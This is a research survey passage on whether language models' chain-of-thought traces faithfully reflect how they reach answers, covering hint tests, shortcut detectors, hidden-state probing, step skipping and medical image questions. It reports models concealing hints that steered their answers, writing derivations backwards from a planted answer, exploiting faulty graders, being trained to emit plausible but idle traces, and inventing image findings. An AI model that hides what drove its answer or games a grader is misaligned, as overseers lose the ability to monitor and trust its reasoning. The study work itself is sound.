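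An answer can also stay the same because the model notices the mistake and corrects it in later steps, and detecting this takes careful reading of the trace. Sometimes there may be no real mistake, since Lanham and colleagues estimate that their method produced a plausible one at least 80% of the time. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a stricter version of the test that deletes every step after the corrupted one, so the model can't write a correction. The test also uses only problems the model had answered correctly, to separate failures to solve a problem from failures to use the steps.

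A changed answer is not conclusive either. Barez and colleagues warn that an edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write itself. The model may then behave unpredictably because the text is strange, whether or not the altered step mattered.

### Hiding the intermediate results

A trace might help merely by giving the model more tokens to compute over, regardless of their content. To test this, Lanham and colleagues replaced the traces with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest trace they had collected for each question. Accuracy didn't rise on any of the eight sets, so this model apparently gained nothing from extra tokens alone. But Barez and colleagues cite later work in which models trained to use such filler solved problems they had failed before, so the result depends on the training.

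Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, kept the steps but hid their results. The task was to decode words in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, for example, "fgnl" stands for "stay". The prompt showed one word being decoded letter by letter. GPT-4 decoded an average of 32% of words correctly with such steps, and none at most shifts without them.

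The researchers then told GPT-4 to go through the same steps but to write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. In another version, they told it to think of the correct letter without writing it down. Performance fell to about the level without steps. The unusual format may have confused GPT-4 a little, though the worked example also had asterisks. The drop is good evidence that the model needed the letters it had written in the original version.

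The letters the model wrote were still often wrong. The table covers 100 words in each row and separates the right answers by whether the trace spelled the word correctly.

| Words and shift | Right answer, right letters | Right answer, wrong letters |
|---|---|---|
| Common words, shift of 13 | 15 | 55 |
| Common words, shift of 4 | 19 | 34 |
| Meaningless strings, shift of 13 | 7 | 19 |
| Meaningless strings, shift of 4 | 7 | 1 |

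For common words with a shift of 13, 55 of the 70 right answers (79%) came after steps with at least one wrong letter. If the steps give S, T, A and Z, the model can still guess that the word is "stay". It can't do this for a meaningless string like "xcbrouw". A shift of 13 is also by far the most common on the internet, where people use it to hide spoilers. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had partly memorized how to decode it and weighed the result of decoding the word directly against the letters in its written steps.

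GPT-4's traces in this task were usually wrong and still necessary, because a nearly correct set of letters narrows down the word.

### Adding and removing a hint

Researchers can also change the prompt instead of the trace. They add a cue that points to one of the options, then check whether the model's answer moves to that option and whether the trace mentions the cue. If the answer moves and the trace doesn't mention the cue, the trace is missing something that decided the answer.

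In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues ran such a test with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one condition, they reordered the options in a few-shot prompt so that the right answer to every example was (A). The reasoning in the examples was still sound, so a model that had learned only the procedure would have had no reason to favor (A). In another condition, the user suggested an answer and asked what the model thought.

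Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts, such as examples whose answer was always (A). When the cue pointed to a wrong option, accuracy on a suite of 13 tasks fell by as much as 36%. With ordinary examples, Claude 1.0 judged the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" plausible because such shots are part of soccer. After examples whose answer was always (A), it wrote that the phrase was not common in soccer and chose (A), "implausible". The researchers read 426 explanations of answers that had followed a cue, and only one mentioned it. The example explanations never mentioned a cue either, which might have taught the models to leave it out, but the models also left it out when the prompts had no examples.

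Newer models' written steps mention hints more often, though not reliably. Barez and colleagues report that in a 2025 study by Chen, Benton and colleagues, the steps mentioned an answer planted in the prompt about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

These tests usually count only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, and some of those switches may be chance. Suppose a model answers 1,000 five-option questions twice without a hint and changes its answer on 80 of them by chance. If the changes spread evenly over the other four options, about 20 will land on the option that a hint would have named. If 100 answers switch to the hinted option when the hint is added, about a fifth of those switches may be unrelated to the hint, and their traces would be accurate in not mentioning it.

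*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might only lead the model to consider one option first, after which it finds a good argument for that option and bases its answer on that argument. The trace would omit the hint, but its steps would still have contributed to the answer. This seems right, and it limits the hint test, which can show that a trace omits a cause but not that the written steps had no effect.

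The results also depend heavily on the grader. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested newer reasoning models with several types of hint and graded the traces separately with a Claude Sonnet model and an automatic pipeline.

| Type of hint | Faithful, according to Sonnet | Faithful, according to the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
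| Grader | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Sycophancy hints have the second-lowest admission rate according to one grader and the highest according to the other. Sonnet judged 2,034 traces of this type, so the difference is far too large to be sampling error. A figure for how often a model admits to a hint therefore means little without the rule for what counts as an admission.

### Watching when the answer is settled

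A model that has its answer from the start should be confident of it early in the trace. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to detect shortcuts. It defines a shortcut sample as a solution whose answer passes when a hint or a loophole in the grader is present but fails once it is removed, and concludes that the model relied on the hint or loophole.

They created shortcut samples in three ways. First, they added "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" to the prompt, followed by the correct answer. Second, they used reinforcement learning on problems that hid the answer, for instance as the question number, until the model learned to exploit it. Third, they trained models with a faulty grader, which for mathematics accepted any answer divisible by 5.

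The detector interrupts the solution after every step. It inserts markers that end the reasoning and open the answer, then measures how the model spreads its probability over the next token. The measure is entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i*. If the model gives one token 90% and another 10%, the entropy is about 0.33. If it divides its probability evenly among four tokens, the entropy is about 1.39. Low entropy means that the model has settled on an answer, and the detector flags solutions in which entropy is low through much of the trace.

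The table shows how well this worked for three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, measured by AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen shortcut sample is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Source of the shortcut | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Hint stated in the prompt | 0.78–0.83 | 0.64–0.71 |
| Disguised hint, exploited after training | 0.86–0.94 | 0.69–0.77 |
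| Loophole in the grader | 0.90–0.95 | 0.70–0.77 |

The detector did better than GPT-4o did when asked to read the traces. In mathematics, its F1 scores were between 0.73 and 0.95, compared with 0.59 to 0.66 for GPT-4o. However, the highest scores are for the faulty grader, where a sample counts as a shortcut only if it fails under the proper grader, so every shortcut sample has a wrong answer. The detector is only moderately reliable for right answers that depend on a stated hint.

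The definition also mislabels some legitimate solutions as shortcuts. Suppose a model can solve a problem without using the hint half the time. If it succeeds when shown the hint and then fails on a single attempt without it, the definition counts its first solution as a shortcut even if it didn't use the hint.

Early confidence can also have an innocent cause. A model that works out an easy problem before writing anything will show high confidence from the first step. Zhang and colleagues used difficult mathematics questions, so their scores don't show how often the detector would wrongly flag answers to easy ones. A model may also start with a strong guess and use the steps to check it. In that case the steps did not produce the answer, but they might have changed it if the check had failed.

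### Reading the hidden states

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs numbers, called hidden states, to the next layer, and researchers can sometimes read intermediate results from them.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. If the model takes both steps internally, it has to identify France before it can get to Paris. One way to look for this intermediate result is the logit lens, which puts the hidden state of a middle layer through the model's final output stage to see which word the model would predict at that point. Another is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognize the intermediate result from the hidden state.

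*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies that used such methods. Some found that earlier layers identify the intermediate item and later layers use it. Models also often take shortcuts by linking the first item directly to the last, and in those cases the intermediate item never appears in the hidden states. In one of the surveyed studies, performance fell by nearly a factor of three without those direct links.

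A model may not use a result that researchers can read from its hidden states. To test whether it does, they can replace a hidden state with one from another run, a method called activation patching. In the baker's problem, they could run a second version with 5 trays, which makes 30 rolls, and copy the hidden state that carries the 30 into the original run. If the answer changes from 15 to 21, the model was subtracting 9 from whatever that state contained. If the answer stays at 15, the model may reach it another way, or the researchers may have patched the wrong place. Barez and colleagues add that such interventions can have unintended effects and that the most detailed methods are hard to apply to large models.

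Barez and colleagues summarize work by Lindsey and colleagues that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table, including a component for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. This shows that a model's account of its method can be wrong even when its answer is right. But the model gave this account after answering, so the case is not direct evidence about steps that a model writes before it answers.

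A second case from the same work does concern such steps. The researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8 and the answer came to 4. Internally, it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen 0.8 because that value would lead to 4, but the derivation looked like an ordinary calculation in the usual order.

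### How much can a model compute without writing?

If a model gives the same answer without its written steps, it may have carried out the steps in its hidden states rather than guessed. For the baker's problem, one layer could compute the 24 and a later one could subtract the 9.

The number of layers limits how many steps a model can compute without writing them down when each step depends on the one before, because a result computed at one layer is available only to later layers. Writing a step down removes this limit, because the model takes the written token as input at the first layer and can continue from there.

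Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, measured how long such hidden chains can get. Their task uses a graph in which several branches lead out from one source. Here is a small invented version, with two branches and the connections in random order:

```
Connections: B–C, S–D, A–B, E–F, S–A, D–E
Source: S    Goal: F
Which branch leads to the goal? Name its first node.
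```

The solver has to go back two steps, from F to E and from E to D, so the answer is D. The main experiment used five branches, so a guess would be right 20% of the time. The test graphs never appeared in training, which rules out memorized answers.

With ordinary fine-tuning on the answers alone, Qwen3-1.7B learned to solve graphs that take two steps and Qwen3-4B those that take three. Beyond that, both were at chance. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that the models were getting too little guidance, because the final answer gives no signal about what each intermediate step should be. They therefore added a small component that tried to predict every intermediate node from the hidden states, and included its errors in the loss:

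loss = answer loss + average of the step losses

The prompt ended with one dot for each step, and the component read the hidden state at each dot. This encouraged the model to store the right node there. The researchers removed the component after training, so the finished model wrote only its answer. With the same number of training updates as before, Qwen3-1.7B solved 18 steps and Qwen3-4B solved 15. The larger model learned the longer graphs more slowly. With three branches and more training, some models reached 31 steps.

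These models wrote no steps, but they were not guessing. In further experiments, Ashuach and colleagues trained models that computed the answer internally and wrote a trace that gave a plausible justification but did not affect the answer.

The longer chains required a label for every intermediate step during training, and the study doesn't show that models develop them without such labels. Each result also comes from a single training run. When a model with ordinary training correctly answers a problem with two or three dependent steps, hidden computation is a reasonable explanation. It is a much weaker explanation when the problem has twenty steps, because memory or a shortcut is then more likely. However, a step in a graph is not directly comparable to a step in arithmetic.

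An idle trace can still be accurate. If the model multiplied 4 by 6 and subtracted 9 in its hidden states, then wrote down those same steps, cutting the trace would not change the answer, yet the trace would describe how the model got it. Lanham and colleagues similarly say that reasoning written after the conclusion is not necessarily unfaithful. Identifying such a case requires evidence from the hidden states that the model computed the 24 and used it, which tests on the trace can't provide.

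### How far can a trace be trusted?

Barez and colleagues argue against relying on traces. For a trace to explain an answer, they say, its steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on them, and the trace must mention every important cause, though not every internal calculation. They also want the reasoning to be sound, but concede that a trace can faithfully record bad reasoning. Unmentioned hints, errors that models silently correct, and shortcuts that appear only in the hidden states each violate at least one of these conditions.

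They think part of the problem is that a model computes along many routes at once, while a trace can describe only one sequence of steps. They also had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers that used reasoning traces, and it labeled 21.7% as basing methods or safety arguments on the assumption that traces reflect the model's internal computation. They recommend continuing to use traces for communication and monitoring, but not treating them as explanations without further tests.

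The main reply is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing. On those tasks the trace is part of the computation, so it has to contain at least some of what led to the answer. Prabhakar and colleagues' ciphers are one example, because GPT-4 could barely decode anything once the letters were hidden. Algebra is another, because it was the task in Lanham and colleagues' tests on which the model was least accurate without a trace and depended on the trace most.

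Barez and colleagues accept much of this reply and agree that researchers should judge faithfulness task by task. They add that a model might use its trace to reach the answer on one prompt but not on another. A trace that the model needs can also omit a cause of the answer. For example, a model may need its steps to reach an answer, even though a hint determined which answer it works toward.

The reply that hard problems force a model to show its reasoning also depends on knowing which tasks are too hard to do without written steps, and that changes with training. Qwen3-1.7B could not manage three hidden steps after one kind of fine-tuning but managed 18 after another. The reply is therefore convincing where researchers have removed the written steps from a particular model on a particular task and seen accuracy collapse, but much less convincing as a general assumption.

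Results for older models may not carry over to new ones. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the traces of its model GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable, mostly in adversarial tests. Monitorability is how well someone can detect misbehavior by reading a trace. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness because the trace only has to reveal the misbehavior, not every cause of the answer. The decline is a reason to repeat the earlier tests on newer models, but it doesn't show that Astra's written steps had stopped contributing to its answers on ordinary problems.

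## When is a skipped step harmless, and when is it a warning?

Suppose a few-shot model answers the baker's problem with "15 rolls are left" but leaves out the multiplication that its examples showed. The model may have a sound shorter method, or it may have remembered the answer or followed a surface cue. The trace may also contain a valid method that the grader failed to recognize. These explanations predict different results on new problems, so changing the problem can often show which one is right.

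### Three readings of the same omission

A model that skips a step may have a competent shorter method, just as most adults can work out 4 × 6 = 24 without writing it down. Models can also do short calculations without writing, as Tang and colleagues found with freshly written two-step problems. A model with such a method should do about as well on new problems when it skips steps as when it writes them all, until the problems become too long to solve without writing.

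Many test problems are on the internet with their answers, and many others follow a template, so a model could answer correctly from memory or a surface cue. It could store the baker problem's answer, 15, or learn to multiply the first two numbers in a story and subtract the third. Either would look like competence on familiar problems. The stored answer fails when the numbers change, and the rule fails when the baker receives 9 rolls instead of selling them.

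A low process score may reflect a flaw in the grader, because many graders reward similarity to a reference solution. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) describes a rubric that gives credit for each annotated standard step in a trace. Of 996 traces with right answers, 66 scored 3 or less for process, which the paper interprets as possible lucky guesses. But a sound method that uses few of the standard steps would also score low. Automatic graders can also raise false alarms, and Gull and colleagues found no cut-off score at which their reward models' precision within right answers reached 0.80. If the grader is wrong, the model should keep solving new problems while losing marks for the same method.

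### Training a model to skip steps

The best evidence that skipping can be harmless comes from fine-tuning, not few-shot prompting. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, trained two small models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and phi-3-mini (3.8 billion), to leave steps out on purpose. They used three tasks:

- rearranging equations written in unfamiliar symbols, to isolate one variable
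- adding numbers digit by digit
- working out which way someone faces after a list of turns

The model first learns from full solutions, each with an instruction such as "Solve it in 4 steps". The researchers then prompt it to solve the same training problems in one or two fewer steps. They keep the shorter solutions that have the right answer, mix them with the full ones and train a model on the mixture. They repeat this cycle five times. Finally, they train a model on the mixed solutions without specifying the number of steps, so the model must determine when to skip one.

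At first, only 8% of Llama 2's equation solutions with one step removed had the right answer. By the end, more than 90% of its shortened solutions did. On the other two tasks, the models did not use fewer steps when asked until the researchers gave them some shortened solutions to start from.

On new problems of the same size as the training problems, accuracy stayed above 99% while the solutions got shorter. Llama 2's addition solutions fell from an average of 2.9 steps to 1.5. The next table shows accuracy on much harder problems, such as adding two numbers of four to seven digits after training on numbers of at most three digits, or following 21 to 30 turns after training on at most 10.

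| Hardest problems | Llama 2, full solutions only | Llama 2, after five cycles | Phi-3-mini, full solutions only | Phi-3-mini, after five cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 7.9% | 8.1% | 4.1% | 11.1% |
| Addition | 0.0% | 4.8% | 5.4% | 15.0% |
| Turns | 42.0% | 51.8% | 62.7% | 73.9% |

Skipping steps did not make the models worse at harder problems, and in most cases they improved. But accuracy on equations and addition stayed low, so neither model had a method that worked regardless of problem length. Extra training on the full solutions alone did not produce the same gains. That comparison is less reliable for equations because results evidently varied a lot from run to run. The skipping model it used scored 14.3% on the hardest problems, while the average over three runs was 8.1%.

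Liu, Guo and colleagues selected the shortened solutions by their final answers, so some flawed ones may have entered the training data. For addition, they also checked the individual steps, and the models became more accurate at adding several digits at once, which is what we would expect from a real shorter method.

Llama 2 also skipped steps before anyone had trained it to. On equations longer than those in its training data, the version trained only on full solutions often wrote too few steps, and its accuracy fell. After the five cycles, its shortened solutions were right more often. A skipped step can therefore mean either that the model failed to follow the procedure or that it can do two steps at once.

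### A valid shortcut is not the same as shortcut reasoning

To multiply 98 by 14, a person can calculate 100 × 14 − 2 × 14 = 1,400 − 28 = 1,372. This skips the usual long multiplication, but the distributive law guarantees the result. Shortcut reasoning instead relies on memory or a pattern that happens to go with right answers, such as choosing the longest option, even though nothing about the problem makes that option correct.

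*Break the Chain* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) objects to treating every shortcut as a spurious pattern, since people legitimately simplify, approximate and try special cases. The objection is fair, but whether a shortcut is valid depends on the question. For example, trying *n* = 1 can rule out a wrong formula but can't prove that a formula holds for every *n*.

Some methods are valid but don't use the skill being tested. If the options for 70 × 16 are 1,123, 1,119, 1,121 and 1,120, a solver can pick 1,120 because a multiple of 70 must end in 0. This doesn't show that the solver can multiply 70 by 16, and the method wouldn't give the answer without the options.

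That example comes from *SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models use valid arithmetic shortcuts at the right time. It pairs each problem that has a good shortcut with a version that has different numbers and no good shortcut. For instance, 98 × 34 becomes 47 × 40. The researchers gave five models an ordinary step-by-step prompt and a number-sense prompt, which encouraged easy calculations, number sense and estimation. The table covers four-digit problems. "Suitable" problems have a good shortcut, and the accuracy columns give the change in percentage points from the ordinary prompt to the number-sense prompt.

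| Model | Shortcut use, suitable, ordinary prompt | Shortcut use, suitable, number-sense prompt | Shortcut use, unsuitable, number-sense prompt | Accuracy change, suitable | Accuracy change, unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 20% | 68% | 70% | +8 | +7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 77% | 78% | +6 | −2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 39% | 86% | 92% | +5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 86% | 88% | −2 | −12 |
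| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 78% | 69% | −7 | −3 |

With the ordinary prompt, the models used an available shortcut in 20% to 39% of responses. The number-sense prompt raised this to between 68% and 86%, so the models could often use shortcuts they didn't choose on their own. But they used shortcuts about as often on problems where none applied. The three stronger models gained accuracy on problems where a shortcut applied, while the two smallest lost accuracy on both kinds of problem.

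A language model classified the responses by whether they used a shortcut. A person who labeled 100 of them found shortcuts somewhat more often (40% with the ordinary prompt and 88% with the other), but the difference between the prompts was still large.

Even a valid shortcut may lead to more errors than working through every step. When Zhuang and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to write out every calculation and avoid shortcuts, it got 90.5% of four-digit problems suited to shortcuts right, compared with 84.5% with the number-sense prompt. On problems not suited to shortcuts, it got 87.2% right, compared with 63.0%.

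### Changing the problem

Each reading predicts a different response to a change in the problem:

| Change | Competent shorter method | Memory or surface cue | Grader error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers | right answer | old answer, or right only if the cue still works | right answer, marked down again |
| More steps | right until too long, then better with written steps | fails once the familiar pattern ends | about as good as solutions with full marks |
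| A fact that contradicts common knowledge | uses the stated fact | may use the usual fact | uses the stated fact |
| A necessary fact removed | says the problem can't be solved | may still give the old answer | says the problem can't be solved |
| A question about the missing value | right value | right or wrong value | right value |

New names should leave the answer unchanged, so a wrong answer after the names change suggests the model depended on the exact wording. New numbers are a stronger test of memory because they change the answer, but they can also remove a legitimate shortcut. Someone who multiplies 98 by 34 easily will find 73 × 34 harder without having memorized anything, so the new numbers should allow the same method as the old ones.

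Testing a model on problems that need more steps shows whether its method still works, but a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. Even a competent solver makes more mistakes on longer problems and can keep track of only so much without writing it down. If accuracy recovers when the model is asked to write out every step on the same problems, it could already carry out the procedure but had tried to do too much at once.

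For the third change, a problem might say that a week has five days in a certain town, where a baker sells 6 loaves a day. The correct weekly total is 30, but a model that relies on the usual seven-day week would answer 42. This answer suggests that the model habitually assumes a seven-day week, but it doesn't show that the model skipped the multiplication, because it might have correctly multiplied 6 by 7.

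Removing a necessary fact can give clearer evidence. If the baker's problem no longer says how many rolls the baker sold, no calculation leads to 15. A model that still answers 15 has probably memorized it. The right response is to say that information is missing, even though a program would mark this wrong. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) describes this kind of test on 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without their images. With the images removed, GPT-4o scored 3.4%, mostly because it refused to answer. The other models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing.

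Asking for the missing value is the easiest test, but its results can mislead. A model asked how many rolls the baker baked can calculate 24 then, even if it hadn't before. It may also invent something that fits its answer. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025. Each model was given a medical image with the patient's age, sex and complaint, and was asked for a diagnosis and then for the finding in the image that had led to it. Radiologists judged 70.2% of the descriptions plausible for the stated diagnosis, but 67.4% of the responses included a finding that was not in the image. Only 24.0% of the diagnoses were right, so these figures mostly describe wrong answers. They still show that a plausible reply to such a question is poor evidence of what the model used.

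### A worked diagnosis

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt shows a model three problems like the baker's, each solved in two lines, a multiplication and then a subtraction. The model correctly answers 90 of 100 new problems. A program searches each trace for the product and doesn't find it in 40 of the 90 with right answers.

Two people read those 40 traces without a reference solution. In 10 of them, the model used another valid method, such as taking away a whole tray and then 3 more rolls, so these are grader errors. The other 30 give an answer with no working. For comparison, the researchers pick 30 problems that the model solved with both steps.

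They write five versions of each problem with new numbers, and a problem passes if the model gets at least four right. If the model were guessing among ten plausible answers, it would get any one version right 10% of the time, so with a single version about 3 of the 30 problems would pass by luck. The chance of guessing at least four out of five is

5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00046

or about 1 in 2,200, so luck is no longer a likely explanation for a pass. They then run the other tests, always with the same three examples in the prompt.

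| Test | Answers without steps | Answers with both steps |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers: passes | 18 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| New numbers: mostly repeats the original answer | 9 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Number sold removed: still gives the original answer | 9 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Baker receives rolls instead of selling them: right answer | 13 of the 18 | 28 of the 29 |
| Asked for the number baked: right value | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

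On nine problems, the model gives the original answer both when the numbers are changed and when the number sold is removed. Memorization is by far the best explanation. On three other problems, the model gives various wrong answers when the numbers are changed, which could come from guessing or careless arithmetic.

The 18 passes show that the model didn't rely only on stored answers, but it could still have used a template. When the baker receives 9 rolls, the right answer is 24 + 9 = 33. On five of the 18 problems, the model subtracts anyway, as if it always multiplied the first two numbers and subtracted the third. It could also have misread the story, but it did so on only one of the 29 comparison problems, so a template seems more likely. The other 13 problems support the view that the model has a competent shorter method.

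Asking the model for the number baked hardly helps, because it gives the right value for 29 of the 30 problems, including all nine that it seems to have memorized. It can multiply 4 by 6, but that doesn't show that it did so to reach its answer.

The researchers then add three more operations to the 13 problems. The model solves 5 without written steps and 12 when told to write every step. Skipping steps is therefore harmless on the short problems but lowers accuracy on the long ones, so a user could reasonably ask for full working whenever a problem takes more than two or three steps.

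The 40 missing steps now divide into 10 grader errors, 9 remembered answers, 5 probable templates, 13 probable cases of a shorter method and 3 that remain unexplained. The 13 are uncertain because the model might have one template for "sells" and another for "receives", and more rewording would be needed to find out. But a rule that still gives the right answer after every relevant change is as accurate as the taught method, whether it is a template or a shorter method. These tests show what the model can do with new versions of a problem, but not how it reached its first answer. It might have remembered the original answer, 15, even though it could have calculated it. Only evidence about the original run, such as an intervention on the model's hidden states, could settle that.

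### What a missing step costs

In the baker's problem, a missing step does almost no harm, because anyone can add the 9 rolls sold to the 15 left and see that the total is 4 × 6. Even a remembered answer is fine if the user checks it. The omission becomes a warning when someone takes the correct answer as evidence that the model will solve other problems that nobody will check.

In a lesson, the step may be what the student needs to learn, and a student who copies a shortcut also has to know when it works. The models that Zhuang and colleagues tested were poor at judging this. Asked whether mental arithmetic or a clever observation would make a problem much faster to solve, GPT-4o-mini answered yes for every problem, including all those with no good shortcut. Counting all of those answers as errors may be a little harsh, since many people would do 47 × 40 in their heads. The models also struggled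 to write practice problems. When asked for one problem that suited a given shortcut and one that did not, they produced a fully valid pair between 2% and 24% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini proposed 1,980 × 2,050, rounded both numbers to 2,000 and gave 4,000,000 as the exact answer, but the correct product is 4,059,000. The researchers advise caution about using such models as tutors without supervision.

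A doctor may act on a model's description of an image as well as on its diagnosis. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, an early model that accepted images, on 207 image quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model chose the right option 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for physicians without reference material. But physicians found flaws in its explanations for 35.5% of its right answers. Its description of the image was flawed in 27.2% of right answers, its reasoning in 12.4% and its medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one case, it correctly identified malignant syphilis but didn't recognize that two pictures taken from different angles showed the same disease.

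One physician graded each explanation. A second reader checked 34 cases and agreed only moderately about the image descriptions (kappa 0.47). Physicians who answered more questions correctly also tended to find more flaws, so the others may have missed some. GPT-4V is now outdated, but newer models have similar problems.

In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026) tested three models from November 2025, and an older Gemini model for comparison, on 327 questions with and without the images. With images, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 74.3% to 85.3% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 70.3% to 76.8%. GPT-5.1's rose only from 71.6% to 74.6%, which could be chance. When the researchers swapped in images from other questions, Gemini 3 Pro's score on the 94 questions from 2025 fell from 83 to 65, so it was using the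 images.

Two radiologists also rated how well each model described the images for those 94 questions. GPT-5.1 had 34 poorly rated descriptions but 19 wrong answers, so at least 15 of its 75 right answers, or 20%, came with a poor description. The same calculation gives at least 8 of 75 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2 of 83 for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures are minimums, and the rating scale differs from the one Jin and colleagues used, so the figures don't show how much models have improved since GPT-4V.

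Models can also describe images that nobody gave them. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six collections of visual questions. Four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, and often described the missing images in detail. The researchers could not reliably tell these descriptions from ones based on real images. The 70% to 80% includes lucky guesses. Guessing alone would score 20% on a five-option test, which is a quarter of the accuracy of a model that scores 80% with images.

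A model that can answer correctly without an image may still use the image when it has one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, therefore kept the images and edited the cues in the answer options. In 306 medical questions, the right option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. Rewriting options to remove that difference lowered average accuracy by 6.6 percentage points. The models chose the rewritten wrong options more often and the untouched wrong options less often, which suggests that the wording had guided some of their choices. The rewriting may also have made those wrong options more believable, so length may not explain the whole drop.

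Information outside the image is sometimes a legitimate cue. Radiologists also consider a patient's age and symptoms, and in von der Stück and colleagues' study, models were right more than twice as often with such information as without it (24.0% against 10.6%). But the researchers warn against counting this improvement as better image reading. They consider a model that neglects the image a problem in clinical practice, because its reliance on the text could hide a wrong or incomplete reading of the image.

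In one of Miki and colleagues' questions, two models reached the right diagnosis but skipped an important step. A pregnant woman had a cyst on her left ovary with a nodule that looked like cancer. All four models correctly chose a benign endometriotic cyst, which two of five newly qualified radiologists did not. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 never mentioned the nodule, and GPT-5.1 put the cyst on the wrong side. Only Gemini 3 Pro explained why the nodule was probably harmless, citing its smooth edge, its appearance on the scan and the pregnancy. A doctor reading either answer that omitted the nodule would have had no sign that the model had considered cancer, and a similar nodule in another patient could be malignant.
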